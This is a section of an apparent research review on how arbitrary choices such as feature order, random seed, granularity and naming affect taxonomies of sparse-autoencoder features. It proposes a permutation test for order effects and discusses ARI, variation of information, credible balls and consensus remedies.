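Researchers who publish feature taxonomies usually test only some of the choices behind them, such as the number of groups or the random seed. None of the studies in this section changed the order of the features, but several show how much a taxonomy depends on other arbitrary choices.

### Kinds of reasoning

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* takes its categories from the features of very small sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The researchers studied nine language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They split the reasoning into sentences, averaged each model's activations over each sentence, and trained SAEs on the averages. For each model they tried ten sizes, from 5 to 50 features, at six layers. OpenAI's o4-mini then named each category from the 100 sentences that activated its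 feature most strongly and 100 random sentences from the category.

To choose the number of categories, the researchers averaged three scores, all based on judgments by GPT-4.1-mini:

- Consistency: how accurately the judge can tell from a category's title and description which sentences belong to it.
- Completeness: how well sentences fit the categories they were assigned to.
- Independence: the share of pairs of categories that the judge considers distinct.

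The combined score rose with the number of categories, so choosing the highest score would have favoured large taxonomies. The researchers instead looked for an "elbow", the point after which more categories add little to the score, though two careful people could easily place it differently. Across the nine models, the elbow generally fell at 10 to 20 categories, but it was lower for some, and the final taxonomies have 5 to 15.

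This kind of consistency doesn't show that a second run would find the same categories, and the researchers tested that separately by retraining one 15-feature SAE with five random seeds. On average, 14 of the 15 features (93.3%) matched between two runs, compared with 30% for Paulo and Belrose's largest dictionaries. But the usual threshold for a match, a cosine of 0.7, may be too lenient here. The paper's appendix reports that the directions within a single small SAE tended to have cosines near 1 with each other. If that was true of this SAE, features for different kinds of reasoning could also have passed as matches. Comparing which sentences each run grouped together would be a better test.

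The seed test doesn't cover the names. A human annotator named the same model's 15 categories from the sentences alone. Eight of the names matched o4-mini's, six matched partly and one didn't match. The annotator tended to describe the subject, while o4-mini described the kind of reasoning, as its prompt had asked. For one category, the annotator wrote "Calculate physical properties" and o4-mini wrote "Applying Known Formulas". o4-mini's prompt has an optional slot for five example categories, which would act as seed labels.

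Seed labels can influence people too. In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, both experts could see GPT-4o's suggested categories when they assigned the features, so their high agreement doesn't show that they would have chosen the same categories independently. Different suggestions might have led both experts to another taxonomy.

### Grouping a circuit in one prompt

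*Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* gave a language model all the features of a circuit at once. The model, gpt-oss-120b, had to sort 50 features into five groups, with each feature in one group. The researchers fixed the number of groups in advance, so a circuit with three or nine natural groups would still have been divided into five.

They compared this with their own method, which uses the texts that activate each feature to calculate a distance between every pair of features, then repeatedly merges the closest groups. They scored each group by having a second language model describe it from half of a sample of its features. The model then tried to pick out the other half from a mixture with features from elsewhere in the circuit, a task on which guessing would score about 0.5.

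| Method | Gemma-2-2B, 50 features | GPT-2, 50 features | Gemma-2-2B, 200 features | GPT-2, 200 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt to a language model | 0.58 | 0.65 | Not run | Not run |
| Distances and merging | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.74 |

The circuits with 200 features didn't fit in the language model's context window. On the smaller circuits, the single prompt did only slightly worse than the researchers' method. The reported uncertainty of about ±0.01 to 0.02 comes from averaging over 200 circuits, so it doesn't measure whether a second prompt with the same features in another order would have produced the same five groups.

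The researchers' own method works from fixed distances, so order could affect it only if two distances were exactly equal and the program had to break the tie.

The paper also proves a condition under which errors in measuring a feature can't change its group. Suppose each group has a centre, and a feature's true average distance is 2 from the nearest centre and 5 from the next. The margin is the difference, 3, and the feature stays in its group as long as the measured distribution of its activations is less than half the margin, or 1.5, from the true one. The researchers suggest leaving features with small margins ungrouped or marking them as uncertain. Such features are probably also the most likely to change groups when the order changes. But the proof takes the centres as given, so it doesn't apply if a new order leads a language model to form different groups.

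### Clusters of labels and clusters of directions

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptViz*, built a feature browser with three levels of detail. For each layer of Gemma-2-2B, it embeds the labels of 16,384 features and merges similar clusters step by step. Users can view 10, 30 or 90 clusters, averaging about 1,640, 550 or 180 features each. Li and colleagues chose these numbers without testing others, although offering three levels at least shows users that the number of clusters is a choice.

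No language model names the clusters. The program picks five keywords for each one by scoring every word t in its labels:

score = (share of the cluster's words that are t) × log(number of clusters / number of clusters containing t)

A cluster's name can therefore change with the number of clusters, even if its members stay the same. If "medical" appears in all 10 large clusters, it scores log(10/10) = 0 because it doesn't distinguish any of them. If it appears in only 30 of the 90 small clusters, its score is positive and it could become a name.

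These names affect how people read the features. In a demonstration of the browser, a user looked for features that responded to "Superman" and "Batman" and found three in clusters named technical, medical and scientific. The user took the cluster names as a sign that these features might not be about superheroes.

Density-based clustering groups features that lie close together and leaves the rest unclustered. Nobody has to set the number of groups, but someone still has to choose how large and how dense a cluster must be, and those settings determine how many features the taxonomy leaves out. HDBSCAN, a common algorithm of this kind, left more than 90% of features unclustered in every layer when run on the decoder directions of SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. For GPT-2, it left about 65% unclustered in the best layer. Some of the clusters it found were very clear, such as one for compass directions.

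Counting the unclustered features as one group can also make two taxonomies look far more alike than they are. Suppose two runs leave the same 90 of 100 features unclustered, and each divides the other ten into two groups of five. Each of the second run's groups has three features from one of the first run's groups and two from the other. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) on those ten features is −0.08, no better than chance. If the researcher counts the 90 unclustered features as a group, the ARI for all 100 is 0.98.

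### When a finer taxonomy conflicts with a coarser one

ConceptViz merges 90 clusters into 30, and those 30 into 10, so each finer cluster lies entirely within one coarser cluster. The reasoning taxonomies are not guaranteed to nest this way, because the researchers trained a separate SAE for each size. A category in the 15-feature version could contain sentences from several categories in the 5-feature version.

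Here are eight invented features of an image model, sorted first into two groups and then into three in two different ways.

| Taxonomy | Groups |
|---|---|
| Coarse | Water: swimming pools, paddling pools, ponds, lakes. Games: pool tables, pool cues, playing cards, chessboards |
| Finer, version 1 | Water: swimming pools, paddling pools, ponds, lakes. Billiards: pool tables, pool cues. Cards and board games: playing cards, chessboards |
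| Finer, version 2 | Pool: swimming pools, paddling pools, pool tables, pool cues. Natural water: ponds, lakes. Cards and board games: playing cards, chessboards |

Version 1 refines the coarse taxonomy by splitting Games, so merging the split groups recovers the coarse ones. Version 2 conflicts with the coarse taxonomy because its Pool group takes two features from Water and two from Games, and merging groups can't separate the swimming pools from the pool tables.

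Both versions have three groups, of four, two and two features, so the number and sizes of the groups can't tell them apart. The ARI with the coarse taxonomy is 0.70 for version 1 and 0.09 for version 2. A more direct measure is

share kept = pairs together in both taxonomies / pairs together in the finer one

The share is 8/8 for version 1 and 4/8 for version 2. It equals 1 only if the finer taxonomy is a pure refinement. But a refinement that groups swimming pools with paddling pools and leaves every other feature in its own group also scores 1, though it is nearly useless, so the share should be read together with the number of groups. For TopicGPT's shuffled bills, the share would have shown how far the 118 topics simply subdivided the original 79.

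Groups like Pool occur in practice. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) reports one in an SAE for CLIP, a model that relates images to text. Swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards were grouped under a single general feature, probably because CLIP learned from captions that use the word "pool" for more than one of them.

### What a sound hierarchy requires

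Grandien and colleagues' hierarchies consist of general "parent" features and more specific "children". A feature can have several parents, so "opening brackets in Python code" could belong under both Code and Punctuation. This avoids some conflicts between ways of sorting, but the result is no longer a partition, so the ordinary ARI doesn't apply.

They set out seven requirements. Every feature should be understandable, children should be more specific than their parents, and the children of one parent should resemble each other. The other four requirements concern activations:

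- Implication: when a child is active, its parent is active too.
- Dominance: when both are active, the parent is usually at least as strong as the child.
- Refinement: when a parent is active, at least one of its children often is too.
- Correlation: among inputs with an active child, the parent tends to be stronger when its strongest child is stronger.

The table below gives invented activations for a parent, "tennis", and its only child, "tennis racket", on five images.

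| Image | Tennis | Tennis racket |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 6 |

The racket feature is active on four images and the tennis feature on three of those, so implication is 3/4. Both are active on images 2, 3 and 4, and the tennis feature is at least as strong as the racket feature on two of them, so dominance is 2/3. The tennis feature is active on four images and has an active child on three, so refinement is 3/4. Across images 2 to 5, the tennis feature is weaker whenever the racket feature is stronger, so the rank correlation is −1.

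On image 5, the child feature is active and the parent is not. Grandien and colleagues call this the hard form of feature absorption. They also identify a soft form, seen in images 2 to 4, where both features are active but the parent's activation falls as the child's rises.

For most SAE designs, the researchers made one feature the parent of another if the first was active for at least 90% of the second's total activation. In the example, tennis is active for 2 + 3 + 4 = 9 of the racket's total of 15, or 60%, so the program would not connect them. Hard absorption therefore removes sensible connections from the hierarchy, while soft absorption leaves them in place but makes the parent's strength a poor guide to how much tennis an image contains.

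#### Results for six designs

Grandien and colleagues trained six kinds of SAE, each with about 6,100 features, on three image encoders. The figures below are for CLIP, averaged over three random seeds.

| Design | Features in the hierarchy | Parents with children | Greatest depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 225 | 3.7 |
| EWG-SAE (groups of features with different sparsity penalties) | 974 | 168 | 2.7 |
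| Matryoshka, nested dictionary sizes | 1,012 | 99 | 3.0 |
| Matryoshka, nested numbers of active features | 3,341 | 1,372 | 5.7 |
| H-SAE (two levels built in) | 6,137 | 361 | 2.0 |
| MP-SAE (finds features one after another) | 0 | 0 | – |

Ordinary TopK SAEs already contained sensible groups of features. Child features were usually more specific than their parents and resembled each other, but the activation strengths of parents and children matched poorly. The Matryoshka SAE with nested numbers of active features did best overall and was the only design with many features below the second level. Some of its depth may come from duplication, because about 1,700 of its features were active on largely the same images as their closest sibling.

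H-SAE shows that a repeatable hierarchy can still mean little. Its design gives each of 361 parents exactly 16 children, so the structure is the same for every seed. Parents and children are reliably active together, but the children were hardly ever more specific than their parents, and many had no clear meaning. When the researchers applied the same measure to the categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, the child was more specific than the parent in 94% of pairs.

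For the other designs, Grandien and colleagues conclude from the small differences between seeds that the learned structures aren't sensitive to training. For TopK, for example, the number of features in the hierarchy varied by only about 42. But the small differences show only that the hierarchy's size and shape are stable. Two runs could each find 225 parents and give them different children, and the researchers don't report comparing which features each run grouped together.

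They varied more of the grouping procedure than the other studies here. Changing the 90% threshold altered the size of the hierarchies, but how the designs compared stayed largely the same. MP-SAE had no hierarchy under the original rule for connecting features. When they connected features by similarity instead, it had one of about 500 features, though only 3% of the children were more specific than their parents. Whether a hierarchy exists at all can therefore depend on the rule for connecting features.

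### Supplying the taxonomy in advance

*TaxoSAE* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a taxonomy and trains the features to fit it, instead of looking for a taxonomy in the features. It uses two taxonomies. One is based on the public database ConceptNet and has 18 animals in six classes, with two broader groups above them. The other draws on the database Freebase and covers facts about people.

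TaxoSAE has a separate SAE for each level, with one feature reserved for each category and thousands of others left free. Training questions are labelled only with the most specific category, and TaxoSAE calculates each higher category's probability by adding up the probabilities of the categories within it. If the first SAE assigns 0.5 to cow, 0.2 to bat and 0.3 to eagle, then mammal gets 0.7 and bird 0.3, and the second SAE learns to activate its mammal feature.

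This worked well for the supplied categories. On questions about the 18 animals, the most active class feature was the right one 87% of the time. On questions about 24 other animals, it was right 64% of the time, compared with 26% for the best-fitting features of ordinary SAEs. The SAEs had never learned which classes the 24 other animals belonged to, so the supplied classes seem to correspond to something in the model's activations. But Guo and colleagues had first trained the language model on questions about the taxonomy's links, which may have helped create that correspondence.

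In tests on the taxonomy of facts about people, removing the part of the training that ties features to categories reduced performance to the level of randomly chosen features. The categories therefore come from whoever supplies the taxonomy, and shuffling the features can't change them. They are still arbitrary. A taxonomy based on how animals move would group bats with eagles instead of cows, and each category in TaxoSAE can have only one parent, so bats can't go in both groups. Guo and colleagues didn't test whether a rival taxonomy of the same animals would fit the activations equally well.

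### Where order could still matter

The table shows what the researchers varied and how order could affect each result.

| Taxonomy | Who or what named the groups | Number of groups | What the researchers varied | How order could matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of reasoning | o4-mini | 5 to 15 | Size, layer, model, random seed | Order of training sentences, and of the examples in the naming prompt |
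| Circuits grouped in one prompt | gpt-oss-120b | 5 | Circuit and model | Order of features in the prompt |
| ConceptViz | Keyword formula | 10, 30 or 90 | Level of detail | Ties between equal distances |
| Hierarchies of image features | A program | 99 to 1,372 parents for CLIP, where any formed | Design, encoder, random seed, connection rule | Order of training images |
| TaxoSAE | The supplied taxonomy | 26 or 27 over three levels | Training losses, layer, model | Order of training questions, but not for the categories themselves |

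No published study seems to have shuffled a list of neural network features before a language model grouped them. Any evidence that order affects feature taxonomies is therefore indirect, inferred from text taxonomies and especially from TopicGPT's test with shuffled bills.

That inference is strongest for growing-list pipelines such as Patel and colleagues', which work much like TopicGPT. It is weaker for a single prompt, because the closest evidence is the experiment with a list of 200 city names, which did not include a rerun in the original order. It barely applies to ConceptViz or Grandien and colleagues' hierarchies, because neither uses a language model to decide which features belong together.

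## How to test a feature taxonomy for order effects

A researcher can test a taxonomy for order effects by running the same pipeline several times on each of several orderings of the features. If order matters, runs on different orderings will disagree more than runs on the same ordering. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, built a similar test for ordinary prompts. They sampled answers to a medical question with and without an added role, such as comedian, and tested whether the role changed the answers by more than the usual variation between samples.

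### The permutation test

For a taxonomy, the test has seven steps:

1. Freeze the features, their labels, the prompts and the model version.
2. Draw several orders of the labels at random.
3. Run the pipeline several times on each order, with a new random seed each time, and tag each partition with its order.
4. Compute the distance between every pair of partitions, for example 1 minus the adjusted Rand index (ARI).
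5. Calculate T, the mean distance between runs on different orders minus the mean distance between runs on the same order.
6. Shuffle the tags among the partitions many times and recalculate T after each shuffle.
7. Calculate p = (1 + b) / (1 + m), where m is the number of shuffles and b is the number that gave a T at least as large as the real one.

Four orders with five runs each give 20 partitions and 190 pairs of partitions. The five runs of each order form 10 pairs, so 40 pairs share an order and the other 150 don't. The shuffles reuse these 190 distances, so they need no further calls to the language model. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,000.

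Suppose every run on the eight invented features ends in either the taxonomy by subject or the taxonomy by form. The distance between two runs is 0 if their taxonomies match and 1.24 if they differ, because the ARI between the two taxonomies is −0.24. The table shows three possible results. The p values come from counting every possible shuffle, and 999 random shuffles would give nearly the same values.

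| Runs out of five that ended in subject categories, by order | Mean distance, same order | Mean distance, different orders | T | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 4, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.003 |
| 4, 4, 1, 1 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 3, 2, 3, 2 | 0.74 | 0.63 | −0.12 | 1 |

The first result is strong evidence of an order effect. In the second, two of the orders led to subject categories four times as often as the other two, but 20 runs were too few to rule out chance. In the third, the pipeline is very unstable, but not because of the order.

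Many published analyses in genetics have left out the 1 added to b and m. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, point out that b/m can be exactly zero, even though the real arrangement of the tags is one of the possible shuffles. Counting that arrangement gives the formula above. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula is exact if every shuffle gives a different grouping of the runs and none repeats the real one. Random shuffles sometimes repeat a grouping, which makes p slightly too large. This hardly matters with 20 runs, since there are nearly 489 million ways to divide them into four groups of five.

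#### How many orders and runs

The test cannot work with only two orders and two runs of each. If runs a and b use the first order and c and d use the second, there are only three ways to divide them into pairs: ab and cd, ac and bd, or ad and bc. A random division matches the real one a third of the time, so even if the real division gives the largest T, p can't fall below 1/3, however many shuffles are used.

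| Design | Total runs | Ways to group the runs | Smallest possible p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 orders, 2 runs each | 4 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 2 orders, 3 runs each | 6 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 3 orders, 2 runs each | 6 | 15 | 0.07 |
| 4 orders, 2 runs each | 8 | 105 | 0.01 |
| 2 orders, 5 runs each | 10 | 126 | 0.008 |
| 4 orders, 5 runs each | 20 | 488,864,376 | 0.001 with 999 shuffles |

Pham and colleagues compared a default run of TopicGPT with an identical rerun and one shuffled run. If order had no effect, each of the three runs would be equally likely to differ most from the other two, so this test could not have given a p-value below 1/3, however different the shuffled run was.

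With a fixed number of runs, testing more orders means fewer reruns of each. If one order in twenty leads to an unusual taxonomy, four random orders will include no unusual ones 81% of the time, and ten will include none 60% of the time. But with 20 runs in total, ten orders get only two runs each, which leaves 10 pairs for estimating the run-to-run noise. I would lean towards more orders when the noise is small and more reruns when it is large. A few trial runs on one order can show how large it is.

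#### What the shuffle assumes

The null hypothesis is that the pipeline returns each partition with the same probability for every order. If this is true and the runs are independent, the 20 partitions are exchangeable, so any arrangement of the tags was as likely as the real one. This justifies comparing the real T with the shuffled ones.

The distances between runs are not exchangeable, because some of them determine others. If run a matches run b, and b matches c, then a must match c. Shuffling the distances across the "same order" and "different orders" groups could therefore give a badly misleading p-value. Suppose that three runs on one order all end in the same subject categories and three runs on another all end in the same form categories. The six distances within an order are then 0, and the nine between orders are 1.24. Only one of the 5,005 ways to choose six of the fifteen distances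 gives six zeros, so shuffling distances gives a p-value of 0.0002. But there are only ten ways to divide six runs into two groups of three, so the correct p-value is 0.1.

For this reason, Rauba and colleagues shuffle the answers and recompute the scores. An earlier version of their work, *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (2024), describes permuting the two sets of similarity scores instead.

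Anything that varies along with the order can also break the assumption. If all runs on the first order happen in August and all runs on the second in October, a change to the model in September will look like an order effect. Mixing the orders in the schedule prevents this. Fixing the random seed causes a different problem, because every rerun of an order then gives the same partition. The distance within each order is zero, so any difference between orders looks significant, even though a new seed might have changed the result just as much.

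Testing random orders measures how much a taxonomy typically changes when the features are shuffled. Researchers can also test orders suggested by psychology, such as one that begins with pairs of features that share a subject, but the result applies only to those orders.

#### Reporting the size of the effect

A small p shows that order probably has some effect, but it doesn't measure the size of that effect. With thousands of runs, p could be 0.001 even if ARI averaged 0.92 between runs with the same order and 0.90 between runs with different orders, a T of only 0.02. If the different-order average were 0.63 instead, T would be 0.29, which would matter to anyone using the taxonomy. Researchers should therefore report T and both averages alongside p.

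T has the advantage of averaging exactly zero over all possible shuffles. By contrast, the effect size in Rauba and colleagues' experiments, which measures how far apart two distributions are, can't be negative. On GPT-4 it was 0.22 for the role of doctor, which had no significant effect, and 0.32 for comedian, which did. A reader who saw only the 0.22 might think the doctor role had changed the answers.

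### Choosing a distance

The permutation test is valid with any distance, but it can only detect differences that the distance measures. Merging two categories lowers the ARI even if every other boundary stays in place. When runs produce different numbers of categories, a second measure can distinguish merged categories from moved boundaries.

Wade and Ghahramani (2015), in *Bayesian cluster analysis*, recommend variation of information (VI) for comparing partitions. For partitions A and B, it is

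VI = H(A | B) + H(B | A)

H(A | B) is the average number of bits, or well-chosen yes-or-no questions, needed to find a feature's category in A for someone who already knows its category in B. In the taxonomy by form, half of the eight features are under Words, and each has a different subject, so finding the subject takes 2 bits. It takes 1 bit for the features under Punctuation or Numbers, so the average is 1.5 bits. In the other direction, each subject contains features of two forms, so finding the form takes 1 bit. The VI between the two taxonomies is therefore 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 bits.

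Suppose one taxonomy merges Medicine and Law into Professions. Someone who knows a feature's category in the merged taxonomy needs half a bit more information, on average, to find its original category. Going from the original category to the merged one takes no further information, so the VI is 0.5 + 0. If either part is zero, one taxonomy is a refinement of the other, and a researcher can see this without inspecting the categories.

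VI has drawbacks too. It isn't corrected for chance, and its maximum grows with the number of features. For N features the maximum is log₂ N bits, which is 3 bits for eight features and 14 for 16,384. A VI of 2.5 bits is therefore close to the maximum in the eight-feature example but might be a modest change in a large dictionary. Wade and Ghahramani note that rescaling VI or correcting it for chance loses some of its useful properties. Reporting both VI and ARI seems safest.

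When a taxonomy has several levels, the simplest way to compare runs is to compute the ARI separately at each level, which shows whether the runs disagree about the broad categories or only the fine ones. To get a single number, a researcher can count how many levels each pair of features shares in each tree, then average the absolute differences over all pairs. If one run puts drug doses and antibiotics in Drugs, under Medicine, they share two levels. If another run puts doses in a separate Quantities category, also under Medicine, they share only one, and the pair contributes a difference of 1.

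None of these measures accounts for category names. Two runs could group the same features but call the category "Medicine" in one and "Dosage instructions" in the other, which would lead the model to add different features to it later. To test whether the names matter, a researcher could give a model each run's list of names, without the members, and have it assign all the feature labels again. If two lists lead to the same assignments, the difference in wording doesn't matter. Assignments also vary between attempts, so each list would need several.

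If a researcher tries four independent measures and reports whichever gives the smallest p-value, the chance of finding a "significant" effect at the 5% level where none exists can be as high as about 18.5%. To keep that chance to 5% or less, the researcher can choose one main measure beforehand or divide the threshold by the number of tests, as Rauba and colleagues suggest for tests of several changes.

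### Adding seed labels and granularity

A researcher can also test seed labels and granularity by crossing them with order. Two sets of seed labels, two target numbers of categories and four orders, with three runs of each combination, make 48 runs. Every pairing of seed labels and target number should use the same four orders. Otherwise, a difference in results between the two sets of seed labels might come from the orders used with them.

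To test the seed labels, the researcher shuffles their tags only among the six runs that share an order and a granularity, computes T within each such block, and averages over the eight blocks. Every comparison is between runs with the same order, so an order effect can't be mistaken for an effect of the seed labels. The test for order works the same way, except that the researcher shuffles the order tags among the 12 runs that share seed labels and a granularity.

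The crossed design also shows whether one choice changes the effect of another. If T for order is 0.30 with one set of seed labels and 0.05 with the other, the second set may fix a choice that otherwise depends on order, such as whether to sort by subject or by form. That could be useful even if the labels are arbitrary. But shuffling tags doesn't give an exact test of this difference, because the runs aren't exchangeable when order and seed labels each have an effect. The researcher can still report T for each set and check whether the difference persists with new orders.

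Comparing taxonomies of different granularity requires a different measure, since a taxonomy with 30 categories must differ from one with 10. The researcher can use the part of the variation of information (VI) that measures the uncertainty about a feature's coarse category when its fine category is known. It is zero if the finer taxonomy only subdivides the coarser one. Noise will usually keep it above zero, so the researcher should compare it with the disagreement between two coarse runs on the same order. The researcher also has to repeat the test for order effects at each granularity, as the example of four points on a line showed.

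### Reporting twenty partitions at once

A co-assignment matrix records the disagreement among the 20 partitions, which publishing only one of them would hide. The matrix has a row and a column for each feature, and each entry is the share of runs that put those two features in the same category.

In the first result above, 10 of the 20 runs ended in subject categories, so drug doses and antibiotics have an entry of 0.5. The separate entries for the four orders are 1.0, 0.8, 0.2 and 0, which shows that order largely determines whether a run ends in subject categories. The overall entry can't show this, because it could also be 0.5 if the categories varied at random between runs. It is therefore useful to compute a matrix for each order as well as the overall one. For a dictionary of 16,384 features, each matrix covers 134 million pairs, though most entries will probably be zero.

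#### Credible balls

Researchers often display such a matrix as a heat map, which Wade and Ghahramani found can make a clustering look more certain than it is. They propose a credible ball instead. They look for the partition with the smallest average distance from the sampled partitions, then find the smallest radius around it that includes 95% of them. They describe the ball by the partitions inside it that have the fewest categories, those that have the most, and those that are farthest from the centre.

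One of their examples groups 82 galaxies by speed. Of 10,000 partitions drawn from the posterior, 9,636 were distinct. The central partition had three clusters, and the 95% ball around it had a radius of 1.83 bits and included partitions with two to fifteen clusters.

The choice of distance affects the centre. On simulated data from four overlapping groups, the centre under VI had four clusters, while the centre under a simple count of disagreeing pairs had nine. With eight times as much data, the VI centre still had four clusters, but the pair-count centre had 41. The pair count tends to put doubtful items in small clusters of their own, which would make a feature taxonomy look finer than most of the runs it summarises.

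You can apply the same method to pipeline runs, but a language model's pipeline has no posterior. A 95% ball around 20 runs is therefore just a region that contains 19 of them, and it doesn't have a 95% chance of containing a correct taxonomy. Even when there is a posterior, Yoo (2018) asks in *Discussion on Bayesian Cluster Analysis* whether credible balls also work as confidence balls, which would contain the truth at the stated rate over repeated samples of data.

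A ball is also a poor summary when the runs split between two taxonomies. If ten runs group the features by subject and ten by form, each taxonomy has an average VI of 1.25 bits from the 20 runs. A partition that puts each of the eight features in its own category has the same average, though no run produced it and it would be useless as a taxonomy. In this case it is better to print both taxonomies and report how often each order produced each one.

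#### Features that never settle

Some features may change category in every run while most of the taxonomy stays the same. To find them, a researcher can list the other features in each feature's category in two runs, then divide the number that appear in both lists by the number that appear in either. The researcher can then average each feature's overlap separately for pairs of runs that used the same order and pairs that used different orders.

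| Overlap on the same order | Overlap on different orders | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The feature has a settled place |
| High | Low | Order decides where it goes |
| Low | Low | The feature never settles |

Features in the last group may have vague labels or no coherent pattern, and a published taxonomy could mark them as unplaced. But a feature's overlap can also be low because its companions moved. If a category of 50 features splits in half, every member loses about half its companions, even if its own label is clear.

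Testing every feature for an order effect requires many more shuffles. Phipson and Smyth calculate that with 1,000 permutations for each of 30,000 genes, about 30 genes would get a p of exactly zero from the b/m formula even if none had any effect. For 16,384 features and 999 shuffles, the figure would be about 16. The correct formula avoids the zeros, but if the 5% threshold is divided by 16,384, a feature needs at least 327,679 shuffles to reach it. The extra shuffles take computing time but don't require calls to a language model.

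### Stable scores and stable partitions

In *Functional Entropy*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) shuffled the input to a clustering step that works much like a growing list. They wanted to predict whether a program written by a language model was correct. They had the model write one program and then ten more for the same task, and clustered the eleven by whether they would behave the same way. If nearly all of them fell into one cluster, the model was probably confident. They used the entropy of the cluster sizes to compute a score.

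The clustering is greedy. The original program starts the first cluster, and a second language model, the judge, then compares each new program with one representative of each existing cluster. The new program joins the first cluster whose representative it matches, or starts its own if it matches none. Order can matter because the judge's decisions may be inconsistent. For example, the judge might match program A with B and B with C, but not A with C. If A comes first, B joins it and C starts a new cluster, but if B comes first, A and C both join it.

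Bouchard and colleagues shuffled the ten extra programs ten times for 100 problems in each of four settings. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a correct program gets a higher confidence score than an incorrect one. They also tracked a simpler score, the share of the ten programs that match the original. Shuffling can't affect this share, so any change must come from noise in the judge's decisions.

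| Setting | AUROC range, entropy score | AUROC range, order-free score | Lowest correlation between runs, entropy score | Lowest correlation between runs, order-free score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.71–0.74 | 0.64–0.69 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| SQL, GPT-4o mini | 0.80–0.83 | 0.74–0.80 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Python, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.89–0.94 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Python, GPT-4o mini | 0.87–0.89 | 0.89–0.91 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

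In three of the settings, the entropy score varied no more than the order-free score, so shuffling had no visible effect on it beyond noise. The entropy score varied somewhat more for Gemini's Python programs. But Gemini solved 91% of the full set of Python problems, so a sample of 100 would contain only about nine failures, and a few changed scores could noticeably change the AUROC.

Bouchard and colleagues' evidence supports the conclusion that the scores aren't sensitive to input order. It doesn't establish their broader conclusion that the clustering isn't, because they don't report comparing the clusters. The partitions {A, B}, {C} and {A}, {B, C} group different pairs, but they have the same cluster sizes and therefore the same entropy. This difference doesn't matter to someone who just needs a confidence score, but it does matter for a taxonomy of features, where the result is usually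 which features belong to each category.

Suppose a paper uses a taxonomy to report that 30% of a model's features concern code. That percentage might stay about the same over twenty runs even as hundreds of features move in and out of the category. A researcher who cares only about the percentage can run the permutation test on it, using the difference between two runs' percentages as the distance. The result wouldn't show which features belong under Code.

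### Reducing order effects

If the test finds a large effect, several changes to the pipeline might reduce it. The table lists the main drawback of each change and how order could still influence the taxonomy.

| Remedy | Main cost | Remaining route for order |
|---|---|---|
| Second assignment pass | Reading every label again | The list of categories |
| Merging similar categories | A few more prompts | Boundaries that merging can't redraw |
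| Consensus over orders | A full run for each order | Close votes between rival taxonomies |
| Best of several orders | A full run for each order, and a way to score them | The limited choice of taxonomies |
| Clustering before naming | An embedding for each label | Starting points in some algorithms, and the naming prompt |
| Set-based prompting | Access to the model's internals | The sequence of batches |

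A second assignment pass is cheap, but TopicGPT already had one, and its two orders still gave an ARI of only 0.63.

There is less evidence on merging. TopicGPT and Patel and colleagues' pipeline can both merge categories at the end, but neither paper reports whether taxonomies built from different orders agreed more afterwards. Egger (2026) says in *TriTopic* that greedy merging after clustering lowers quality, but doesn't test this separately. Running the permutation test before and after merging would show whether merging reduces order effects in a given pipeline, with little extra work.

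#### Combining or choosing between runs

Egger's own program for finding topics in documents builds a consensus from many runs of a clustering algorithm, each with a different random seed. A co-assignment matrix records how often each pair of documents lands in the same cluster. The program then repeatedly merges the documents that are most often clustered together, and selects the resulting partition with the highest average adjusted Rand index (ARI) against the individual runs. The same method would work on runs that present the features in different orders.

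In Egger's benchmarks, the consensus program's agreement with the correct categories varied across random seeds with a standard deviation of 0.007, compared with 0.026 for BERTopic, a widely used program that clusters embeddings. These figures measure how much accuracy varies, not whether two runs group the same documents together. The consensus program took 65 seconds on average and BERTopic took 11, but the programs differ in other ways too, so consensus may not explain the whole gap. With a language model in the loop, running twenty orders would take twenty times as much computation as running one, and someone would still have to name the final categories.

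Consensus works best when the runs are noisy versions of one taxonomy. If 11 runs group features by subject and 9 by form, the consensus would use subject categories, and it would use form categories if the numbers were reversed. A change in one or two runs could therefore replace the whole taxonomy. To check for this, a researcher can build two consensus taxonomies from separate sets of feature orders and compare them.

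Wang and Dunson's fast algorithm and Crook and colleagues' extension of it can keep the best of several orders because the statistical model provides a score. A score invented for a language model's taxonomy may have its own bias. The score for kinds of reasoning, for example, would have favoured whichever order produced the longest list. An alternative is to keep the run with the smallest average VI from the other runs. Unlike a consensus, this run has group names written by the pipeline, but it shares a consensus's weakness when two taxonomies are about equally common.

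#### Taking the grouping away from the language model

Clustering embeddings before a language model names anything removes most of the ways order can affect the result, but the result can still be unstable for other reasons. Egger reports an adjusted Rand index (ARI) of about 0.72 between runs of standard tools with different random seeds, so changing the seed can alter the result as much as shuffling the input. The ratings in Nakashima and colleagues' study suggest that clustering first may also lower quality.

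*How Much Structure Do LLMs Need?* (2026) compares six pipelines for describing groups of scientific papers, each giving the language model less control over the structure than the last. At one end, the model writes the cluster descriptions from the search query alone. In the middle, it reads the papers and forms the clusters itself. At the other end, an algorithm forms the clusters and the model only describes them. Running each pipeline with its input in several orders would show how much of the grouping a model can do before order starts to matter.

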